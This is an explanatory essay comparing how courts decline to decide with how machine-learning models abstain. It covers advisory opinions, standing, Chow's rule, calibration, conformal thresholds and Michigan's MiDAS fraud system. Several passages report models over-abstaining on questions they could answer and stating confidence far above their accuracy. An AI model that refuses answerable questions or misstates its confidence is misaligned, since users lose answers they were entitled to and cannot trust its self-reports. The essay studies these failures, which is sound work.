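# When AI systems should decline to decide: lessons from courts and from machine learning

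## What it means for a court or a model to decline to decide

Abstention means withholding a verdict on a question somebody has asked. A verdict here is any committed answer, such as a court's ruling or a model's conclusion that a scan shows a tumour. Courts have long had rules on when they may or must abstain, and machine-learning researchers have devised methods that let a model answer some questions and abstain on others.

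The best-known American example comes from the summer of 1793. France and Britain were at war, the United States wanted to stay neutral, and foreign ships in American ports kept raising legal questions that President Washington's cabinet had trouble answering. On 18 July, Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson wrote to John Jay, the first chief justice. In *Thomas Jefferson to John Jay*, he explained that he wanted the Supreme Court's help because the judges' knowledge would guard against dangerous mistakes and their authority would win the respect of all parties. But he first asked whether the judges could properly advise the government at all.

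On 8 August five of the six Justices, including Jay and Wilson, wrote to Washington declining to answer the questions. They said that the separation of the three departments of government, and their own position as judges of a court of last resort, were strong arguments against deciding such questions outside a lawsuit. They added that the Constitution lets the president call for opinions from the heads of the executive departments, and that its drafters seemed to have limited the power to those departments on purpose. The cabinet's draft list of questions included whether Americans could sell ships in their own ports to both sides, and whether those ships could have openings cut for guns. Nothing in the letter suggests that the Justices found such questions too hard.

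Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small town's public library opened. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations, so it can nearly always produce a plausible year. The model's training data contain nothing about this library, but many libraries in similar towns opened in the early twentieth century, so it could confidently state "1908" with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of being right. Instead, it outputs "I don't know." The model declines because it has little evidence for any particular year, whereas the Justices declined because they thought they were the wrong people to ask.

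### Jurisdiction, merits and justiciability

A court's jurisdiction is its legal power to hear a case. Without it, a judge cannot rule for either side, even if the right result looks obvious. The merits are the substance of the dispute, such as whether the defendant broke the law. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction ends the lawsuit without deciding the merits, so another plaintiff may raise the same question later.

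A 2024 case has all of these parts. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. A trial judge in Texas in effect ordered the drug off the market, and an appeals court upheld part of the challenge. The Supreme Court then unanimously threw out the suit without deciding whether the FDA had acted lawfully, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court preserves access to abortion pill*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that the plaintiffs neither prescribed nor used the drug and that the FDA required nothing of them. They therefore lacked standing, which requires an injury that the plaintiff has suffered or likely will suffer, that the defendant likely caused or will cause, and that a court order would likely remedy. The relaxed rules stayed in force.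 Declining to decide a case usually gives one side the outcome it wanted, as it did here for the FDA.

Standing is one of the justiciability doctrines, the US rules on whether a dispute is fit for a court to decide. *Introduction to the Justiciability Doctrines*, by the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, lists it with ripeness (whether the dispute has developed enough to decide), mootness (whether there is still a dispute), the political question doctrine (which leaves some matters to Congress or the president), and the ban on advisory opinions. *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*, a teaching page from UMKC's law school, gives an example of mootness. A rejected applicant challenged a law school's affirmative action policy, and a lower court ordered the school to admit him. By the time the Supreme Court heard argument in 1974, he was in his last semester. The Court dismissed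 the case as moot, with four Justices dissenting.

The Constitution's text mentions none of these doctrines. The Supreme Court created them, some as readings of Article III, which deals with the federal courts, and some as rules of prudence that Congress may override. According to Chemerinsky, one purpose of the doctrines is to improve the quality of decisions. Federal courts can do little investigating of their own, so they depend on opposing parties with something at stake to bring them the facts and arguments. Another purpose is to save the courts' time and credibility for the cases that need them. The law professor Alexander Bickel took this idea furthest, in defence of what he called the "passive virtues".

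### Why federal courts give no advisory opinions

Article III of the U.S. Constitution extends the judicial power to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to mean that a federal court may state the law only while settling a real dispute. A statement of law made without such a dispute is an advisory opinion. Chemerinsky divides the requirement into two tests.

A court can decide only a live dispute between adversaries. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), the plaintiff had sued at the defendant's request, and the defendant had paid for and directed the litigation, so the Supreme Court held that the suit had to be dismissed. Even Congress cannot waive this requirement. It passed a statute authorizing lawsuits to test an earlier law on the allotment of Native American land, but in *Muskrat v. United States* (1911) the Court declined to decide the case because the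 claimants and the government did not have opposing interests.

The ruling must also be likely to change something. In 1792 Congress asked federal judges to assess the pension claims of disabled veterans, but let the secretary of war disregard their findings. Five of the six Justices, sitting as circuit judges, found the task unconstitutional because an official could revise their decisions. So the Justices who wrote to Washington a year later were already opposed to giving nonbinding answers.

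Modern courts treat the 1793 letter as the origin of the ban. Kavanaugh cited it for the rule that federal courts give no advisory opinions "even when requested by the President". It is much less certain that its signatories meant to lay down a constitutional rule. Burset (2021), in *Advisory Opinions and the Problem of Legal Authority*, observes that English judges had routinely advised the Crown, that the Massachusetts constitution of 1780 required judges to give such opinions, and that some of the first Justices held executive posts while on the bench. On this reading, the Justices were claiming the freedom to refuse rather than saying they lacked the power to answer. The wording at least partly supports this, because "strong arguments against the Propriety" of answering fall short of a prohibition. The timing also fits, since four of the Justices first told Washington that the point was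 difficult and that they wanted to consult their absent colleagues, and they took three weeks over it. Burset also finds no evidence that Jefferson ever sent the list of questions, though Chemerinsky writes as if the Justices had it before them, so they may have turned down only an invitation to be consulted.

Judges in England, British-ruled Bengal and the United States all turned against giving advice within a few decades. Burset argues that lawyers had stopped agreeing on how much weight a judge's statement carried outside a lawsuit, and that judges feared readers would give it too much. When the judges in Calcutta made an exception in 1777, to settle which of two men was governor-general, they said they wanted their opinion to persuade by its reasoning and not by its authority. Readers can likewise give too much weight to a chatbot's guess when it is written in the same even prose as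 its well-founded answers.

Courts can give advisory opinions and still function as courts. Several American states, including Massachusetts and Florida, allow their courts to give them, as does the statute of the International Court of Justice. A legislature that learns in advance that a bill is unconstitutional can fix it before it harms anyone. Federal courts forgo that benefit because of their place in a particular system of government, and a defence of the ban based on that place has little relevance to a hospital's diagnostic model.

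### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Researchers can measure a model's abstention in a way that nobody can measure a court's, because they can test the model on questions whose answers they already know. Selective prediction methods let a model answer some questions and abstain on others. Researchers evaluate these methods by coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate on those questions.

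Suppose a model answers all 100 questions it is given and gets 80 right. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. Its developers then have it withhold the 30 answers in which it has least confidence. Of the remaining 70 answers, 63 are right and 7 are wrong, so coverage falls to 70% and selective risk to 10%. Of the 30 withheld answers, 13 would have been wrong and 17 right. Some of those 17 may have been lucky guesses, which the model was right to withhold. The others are cases of over-abstention, in which a model declines a question it could properly have answered. Coverage and selective risk need to be read together, because a model can bring its selective risk close to zero by answering almost nothing.

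The choice of which 30 answers to withhold depends on the model's confidence, so it matters how reliable that confidence is. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough for good abstention, because the model's confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 50% confidence to its answer on every true-or-false question, and gets half of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which answers to withhold.

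### Refusal, hedging and silence

A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is doing something else again. Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful or against policy, and the model may be perfectly able to comply. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, draw the line in the same place: a model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, and refuses for reasons of safety even where it could answer well. (Their experiments also found the two behaviours linked inside the models they tested.)

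The distinction between abstention and refusal matters because they have different remedies and fail in different ways. A model abstains when it lacks adequate grounds for an answer, so supplying a missing document or using a better model may remove the need to abstain. It refuses when an answer could cause harm, and better evidence about nerve agents would only make the answer more dangerous. A developer who counts both as "declined" cannot tell whether the model lacked evidence or was avoiding harm. A user who reads only "I can't help with that" cannot tell either, and so does not know whether to supply more information or give up. Courts sometimes blur this distinction too. A judge who avoids a case to protect the court's credibility is considering the effects of answering. Chemerinsky, who has argued that the Court's legitimacy is not fragile, thinks protecting it should not be a primary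 aim in constitutional cases.

Hedging is different from both. "Probably around 1908" is a qualified verdict, and the person who asked can act on it and be misled. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, uses the term more broadly, for a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, cautious answers with a disclaimer and refusals on grounds of harm. It uses "partial abstention" for cases where a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. This broad definition suits a survey, but it makes error rates hard to interpret, because a hedged wrong answer can be counted as a withheld one.

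To abstain, a court or a model has to say that it is declining to decide. The Justices wrote back, and Washington knew from their letter that the decision would stay with the executive. If they had ignored Jefferson, Washington could not have known whether they were refusing to advise him or their reply was delayed in the post. Wen and colleagues likewise class a model that ignores or reframes a question as failing to follow instructions.

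### Four grounds for declining

Most of the reasons that judges and model developers give for abstention come down to one of four.

- The risk of error is too high. The nearest legal doctrine is the standard of proof, the degree of certainty that a judge or jury needs before finding a fact. The machine-learning method is selective prediction with a confidence threshold, below which the model withholds its answer.
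- Facts are missing. Courts dismiss disputes that are not yet ripe. Researchers train models to detect unanswerable questions, such as a question about a passage that does not contain the answer.
- The question has no settled answer. Some courts have considered declaring a non liquet (Latin for "it is not clear"), which means that the law does not settle the question before them. Developers can train a model to set out the competing views without choosing among them.
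- Someone else should decide. American judges have the political question doctrine, and also federal abstention, the separate set of doctrines by which federal courts give way to state courts. The matching method is learning to defer, in which a model learns which inputs to pass to a human expert or another system.

The standard of proof fits the scheme least well, because a party who fails to meet it loses. The court declines to find the fact but still gives a verdict, whereas a model that abstains gives no answer.

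One way to tell the grounds for declining apart is to ask what would make an answer proper. More facts would help if facts were all that was missing, but they would not have changed the Justices' minds in 1793, because the Justices thought that answering was outside their role. Similarly, a more accurate model might give the library's opening year, but it would not answer a question that the law leaves open. The grounds can also overlap in a single case. The Justices could have declined for lack of facts as well, because Jefferson offered them "abstract questions".

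### The three perspectives of the 2024 survey

Before 2024, researchers had mostly studied each reason for a language model to abstain separately. Wen and colleagues put these reasons into one framework with three perspectives. The query perspective covers questions that are ambiguous, incomplete, in conflict with other information or beyond what anyone could know. The model-knowledge perspective covers questions the model is likely to get wrong. The human-values perspective covers requests that threaten safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's personal opinions.

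The formal version gives each perspective a score between 0 and 1. For a query *x* and a candidate response *y*, *a(x)* is how answerable the query is, *c(x, y)* is the model's confidence in the response, and *h(x, y)* is how well the query and response fit human values. The function *r(x, y)* gives the degree of abstention. If any of the three scores is 0, *r* is 1 and the system abstains fully. If all three are 1, *r* is 0 and the system returns its answer. In all other cases, a function *M*, chosen by the system's designer, combines the scores to set *r*.

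Nearly all real cases lie in between, so whether the system answers depends mostly on the choice of *M*. Suppose a query has answerability 0.9, confidence 0.3 and value alignment 1. A designer who averages the scores gets about 0.73, which looks like a reason to answer. A designer who instead requires every score to exceed 0.5 has the system abstain. Averaging lets the question's clarity and harmlessness offset the model's low confidence, which seems hard to justify. Wen and colleagues leave *M* to be chosen for each application.

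*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the causes of abstention under the same three headings. The query perspective covers two of the four grounds, missing facts and unsettled questions. Model knowledge corresponds to the risk of error, and human values largely concerns refusal. No score measures the fourth ground, that the decision belongs to someone else. A question can be clear, harmless and well within a model's competence and still be for a doctor, a voter or a judge to decide. For such a question, *a*, *c* and *h* would all be close to 1. Washington's questions to the Supreme Court were roughly of this kind.

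## Declining because the risk of error is too high

A wrong answer can do harm, but abstaining also has a downside, because it leaves the person who asked without an answer. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in 1970, uses how bad each outcome is to calculate the confidence threshold below which a model should abstain.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs *c_e* and an abstention costs *c_a*. If the model's likeliest answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *c_e* on average, while abstaining always costs *c_a*. The model should therefore answer when

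(1 − *p*) × *c_e* ≤ *c_a*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1 − *c_a* / *c_e*.

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining, the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that either choice will do at exactly the threshold, where answering and abstaining both have an expected penalty of 2. Only the ratio of the penalties matters, so penalties of 50 and 10 give the same threshold. If the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error, a model should never abstain on a yes-or-no question, because its more likely answer is right at least half the time.

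Suppose a labour agency has a model read the files in 100 wage claims and predict whether the employer owes the worker money. The table sorts the claims into five groups of 20. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the employer actually owes money in 19 of the 20 claims in group A, in 17 of those in group B, and so on.

| Group | Probability that the employer owes money | Likelier verdict | Confidence in that verdict | Wrong verdicts out of 20 |
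|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | owes | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | owes | 0.85 | 3 |
| C | 0.60 | owes | 0.60 | 8 |
| D | 0.40 | does not owe | 0.60 | 8 |
| E | 0.10 | does not owe | 0.90 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the model gives verdicts in groups A, B and E and abstains on C and D. Its coverage is 60%, and 6 of its 60 verdicts are wrong, so its selective risk is 10%. At a threshold of 0.9 it also abstains on group B, which lowers coverage to 40% and selective risk to 7.5%.

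The stricter threshold produces fewer errors but a higher total penalty. At 0.8, six errors and 40 abstentions give a penalty of 140. At 0.9, three errors and 60 abstentions give a penalty of 150. The model avoids three errors in group B by abstaining 20 more times, which removes 30 from the penalty but adds 40. A model that never abstained would make 22 errors, for a penalty of 220.

### The risk-coverage curve

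A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. As the agency lowers the threshold, the wage-claim model's selective risk rises from 5% at 20% coverage to 7.5% at 40%, 10% at 60% and 22% at 100%. Each point on the curve is a policy the agency could choose, and the best choice depends on the costs.

The curve also shows how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model's curve with that of an imaginary model that gives the same answers but ranks every right one above every wrong one. The wage-claim model has 78 right verdicts, so with perfect ranking it could answer 78 claims without an error. Its actual error rate is already 10% when it answers 60.

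Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to five causes: questions the input cannot settle, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as changed conditions. They also show that rescaling a model's confidence, which developers often do, for example by turning every 0.95 into 0.85, does little to close the gap. Rescaling can fix the calibration, but it rarely changes how the answers rank, so the model still makes about the same errors at any given coverage.

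### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. Developers who don't have them can instead choose a maximum error rate, say 10%, and look for a confidence threshold that meets it on held-out data, meaning questions with known answers that they kept out of training. The confidence scores then only have to rank answers reasonably well.

A threshold can pass on held-out data by luck, so developers need a safety margin. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a standard formula for the margin, √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of answers above the threshold and δ is the chance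 of failure that the developers will tolerate. Suppose the target is a 10% error rate, δ is 10%, and 5% of the answers above the threshold are wrong. With 500 answers, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the bound is 10.5% and the threshold fails. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 3.9 points, so the bound is 8.9% and the threshold passes.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a counterexample to an earlier rule that had a proof behind it. That rule chose the most permissive threshold that passed on held-out data. The error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens, because each newly accepted right answer lowers it and each wrong one raises it. A threshold can therefore fail while a looser one passes by chance. Their corrected rule starts from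 a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and loosens it by a limited number of steps. It often gains little coverage when the starting threshold has little room for error.

Many of these methods are called conformal methods, and some of them return a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. Conformal methods work with any model, but their usual guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantees also cover the accepted answers as a whole, so some accepted answers could have a 40% chance of being wrong even if the overall error rate is 10%.

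A weak model must abstain often to reach a low error rate, whatever threshold is chosen. Kotte shows that if a model's error rate on all questions is μ and the target is a lower rate α, the model must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. This minimum is enough only if every withheld answer would have been wrong. For the wage-claim model, with μ = 0.22 and α = 0.10, the minimum is about 13%. The model actually has to abstain on 40% because its confidence does not separate wrong verdicts from right ones within groups C and D. On one set of factual questions, the models that Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target would require them to abstain on at least 78%.

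### Reading confidence from a language model

An image classifier usually outputs a probability for each label, but a chatbot outputs text, so researchers have to get a confidence score some other way. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines all of the four common signals below except the internal probe.

- Token probabilities: a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it outputs. Researchers average these over the answer.
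- Agreement among samples: researchers ask the same question several times and count how often the commonest answer appears. If 3 of 10 samples say that the town library opened in 1908, the confidence is 0.3.
- Stated confidence: researchers ask the model for the probability that its answer is right.
- Internal probes: researchers train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

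Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, and for many commercial models it is the only one available, but its quality varies a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and measured their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer.

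Other tests have found severe overconfidence in newer models. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. When the test buried the relevant evidence, models from six labs gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more. A confidence threshold of 80% would have let all of those wrong answers through.

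A model can be badly overconfident and still rank questions usefully. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and forecast its chance of settling each one (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On the 87 that proved suitable, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Still, when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It settled three of the nine conjectures with forecasts of at least 80%. A mathematician could reasonably use these forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

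In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, which would explain why it is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Kumaran asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, and later asked whether they would show the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that later choice much better than it predicted correctness. In four models that do not reason step by step before answering, token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 51% to 68% for stated confidence. If Kumaran is right, making a model abstain when its stated confidence falls below a threshold mostly reproduces the choice it would have made anyway.

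Internal probes do much better on factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 to 38 times smaller for a probe than for stated confidence. In one case, a model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated 85% confidence, whereas the probe gave 66%. The probe mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. It was little better than a majority vote at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question. On mathematics, its scores still ranked answers but no longer matched actual success rates. It also requires access to the model's internals.

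Measuring agreement among sampled answers needs no such access. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming, and two that measure agreement did best overall, though results varied by task. Generating many answers takes more computation, however, and consistent mistakes can receive high confidence. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its confidence score is 1.

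### Checking an answer or choosing to abstain

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study, distinguishes "attached" from "merged" abstention. In an attached system, a separate component handles abstention, typically by withholding the model's finished answer if confidence is below a threshold, as in the wage-claim example. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the possible answers, and the model learns in training when to give it. For example, developers might set a training penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining. The best policy under those penalties is Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8.

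Schuster prefers merged systems, partly because they fit better with what philosophers mean by suspending judgment. An attached system first determines whether a tumour is malignant, then abstains based on a separate question, whether that answer is certain enough. Merged systems can also give better explanations for abstaining. Schuster describes an experiment in which researchers scrambled the labels on a tenth of the training images and added a smudge to each one. The model learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was the reason. An attached system could only have reported that its confidence was too low.

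Attached systems have practical advantages, however. The labour agency can move its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 without retraining, and can check how many of the withheld verdicts were right. In a merged system, the developers build into the training how much worse an error is than declining, which makes that judgement harder to inspect or change.

A chatbot that outputs "I don't know" looks like a merged system, but it may use something like a threshold internally. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round, measured from token probabilities, predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%. By Chow's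 rule, that is the right threshold if an error is a little over four times as bad as an abstention. In a different model, the researchers could move the abstention rate from 66.5% down to 7% by changing the internal activations linked to confidence.

GPT-4o often abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on 566, so it avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for an abstention, the option is still worthwhile, since the total penalty falls from 3,630 to 2,472. Part of the caution probably came from the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry."

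### How courts handle the same doubt

On a common view in philosophy, a person whose evidence supports neither a claim nor its denial should suspend judgment. A trial court in that position rules against whichever party has the burden of proof. In an ordinary American civil case the burden is on the plaintiff, who must show that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. (A criminal jury that cannot agree gives no verdict, but the obstacle there is disagreement among the jurors.)

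The standard of proof has a justification much like that of Chow's rule, except that the court cannot abstain. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true, *a* the harm of wrongly ruling for the plaintiff and *b* the harm of wrongly ruling for the defendant. The expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *a* from ruling for the plaintiff and *q* × *b* from ruling for the defendant, so the plaintiff should win when *q* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. Courts generally avoid putting a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the reasoning is similar.

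The next table runs the 100 wage claims under several rules. The court has the same probabilities as the model.

| Rule | Errors against employers | Errors against workers | Claims left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstains below 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Worker must show that the claim is more likely true than not | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Worker must prove the claim to 0.8 | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Employer must disprove the claim to 0.8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |

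A higher standard of proof protects one side by causing more errors against the other, and the burden of proof determines which side bears the errors in the 40 doubtful claims. The employer owes money in exactly half of these claims. If workers have to prove their claims to a probability of 0.8, 20 workers with good claims lose. If employers have to disprove the claims to the same standard, 20 employers who owe nothing have to pay. Either way, there are 26 errors, compared with 22 under the ordinary civil standard.

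The model makes only six errors, partly because the table doesn't count what happens after the model abstains. If nobody else decides the 40 open claims, the employers keep the money and 20 workers go without wages they earned. The outcome is the same as if those workers had to prove their claims to a probability of 0.8, even though nobody chose to impose that burden. The main difference is that someone else can still decide an open claim, whereas a worker who loses in court usually cannot sue again over the same wages.

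Courts and legislatures have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and they generally give reasons. The US Labor Department used to let coal miners who claimed benefits for black lung disease win when the evidence was evenly balanced. In 1994, in *Director v. Greenwich Collieries*, the Supreme Court struck down that rule because a federal statute puts the burden on whoever asks for the order. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*, a 1946 wage case, the Court held that when an employer has not kept proper records, a worker needs only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of the unpaid work, which the employer must then rebut. Otherwise employers could benefit from keeping bad records.

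### Objections to thresholds

Chow's rule gives the best policy only if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. Suppose the wage-claim model reported 0.85 instead of 0.60 for its verdicts in groups C and D. With a threshold of 0.8, it would then issue all 100 verdicts, and 22 would be wrong.

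One reply is that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a model with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same choice whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps with small errors, but not with a model that succeeds a third of the time when it forecasts 80%. For larger errors, developers can set the threshold from held-out results and use the model's confidence only to rank cases. That would have exposed the problem with groups C and D, but would not have separated them from group B.

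Changed conditions are a more serious problem because they undermine the held-out results too. An agency might set its threshold using claims from restaurants and then start receiving claims from delivery drivers. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 16 of these transfers, the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target. In 14 of those 16, the error rate among the accepted answers was also above the target.

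Researchers have responded with methods that adjust the threshold as questions come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents one with a guarantee that holds even if an adversary controls the feedback. The guarantee allows for some excess error, and this allowance halves each time the number of questions quadruples. But a different adaptive method that Kotte tested missed the target on the same 14 transfers, though it helped a lot when conditions changed gradually. Kotte also tested a monitor that is given the right answer to every question, including those on which the model abstained, and it correctly certified none of the 16. Such complete feedback is hard to get because someone has to find the right answer to each question, and people probably use the model for questions that nobody has answered yet.

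The costs are also open to dispute. An agency with a long backlog might set the cost of an abstention at 5 instead of 2, and its model would then never abstain. A worker with a doubtful claim might prefer an abstention that leads to a hearing over a quick verdict for the employer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that the costs are usually unknown in practice, and describes methods that limit the share of abstentions instead.

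An agency can limit abstentions or errors without stating what each costs, but the limit still implies a view about those costs. With a 10% limit on errors, the wage-claim model answers groups A, B and E. It would answer the same groups if the cost of abstaining were anywhere from 15% to just under 40% of the cost of an error. An agency that chooses the 10% limit has in effect accepted a ratio in that range, even if it never considered the ratio.

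A better reply is to state how much weight errors and abstentions are given, and to defend those weights. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court had to choose the standard of proof for committing someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. It required more than the ordinary civil standard because the person stands to lose much more from a mistake than the state does. Anyone who disagrees can read that reasoning and argue with it. The workers whose claims the model leaves open could do the same only if the agency told them that it had counted an error as five times as bad as an abstention, and why.

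## Declining because facts are missing

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had obtained benefits by fraud. Fraud requires an intention to mislead. MiDAS could not establish what anyone intended, yet it issued tens of thousands of fraud findings. A stricter confidence threshold might have stopped some of them, but someone would still have had to gather the missing evidence of intent.

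### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. If an employer's wage records did not match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, the system issued a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any error was unintentional. The questionnaire did not state the facts behind the accusation or warn that failing to reply would count as fraud.

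Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped receiving benefits ten months before the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming benefits. Her silence was very weak evidence of fraud, because she probably had not read the questionnaire.

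Courts can also enter a default judgment against a defendant who ignores a lawsuit. But the plaintiff must first deliver a complaint that sets out the accusation, with a summons warning that the court may rule against a defendant who fails to respond. Those steps give the defendant a fair chance to respond and make silence somewhat more informative.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed, as the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Many findings were therefore wrong even when a person was involved, and staff could apply the same rules as the software. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS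 was often right about the overpayment but had no basis for finding fraud.

Many accounts put the error rate at 93%, a figure from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17 covered in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies that rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the final review implies about 70%. Kohl also notes that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The agency collected money from its errors, at least until people challenged them, so it had little financial reason to wait for better evidence.

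In September 2015 the US Labor Department told the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. In a 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted that warning and the testimony of an agency lawyer who had advised against the automatic rules. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

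### Standing, ripeness and mootness

Cahoo and four others also sued two companies that had helped create MiDAS, and the companies replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing requires injury, causation and redressability (whether a court order would help). The companies argued that there was no injury because agency staff had taken part in the plaintiffs' cases, and no causation because the agency had written the rules. The judge rejected both arguments because the plaintiffs had received fraud findings under the same rules, whoever applied them, and the companies had worked closely with the agency to develop and run the system. Redressability was not in dispute, since the plaintiffs wanted damages.

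Injured plaintiffs can supply facts that a group with a general objection to automated decisions could not, such as what the agency sent them and when they lost money. Such facts changed the outcome of *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw), in which a federal appeals court ended the claims against two agency supervisors in 2023. An earlier ruling had let the case proceed on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. Evidence then showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no current benefits, and that each had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money. The court held that no clearly established law covered that situation, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

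Ripeness concerns whether a case has come to court too early. In 1962 Congress required makers of prescription drugs to print a drug's generic name on labels and advertisements that carried its brand name. The FDA then required the generic name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the government had enforced the rule against any of them, and an appeals court held that there was no actual dispute yet. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Harlan wrote in *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner* (1967) that a court should weigh the fitness of the issues for decision and the hardship to the parties of withholding a decision.

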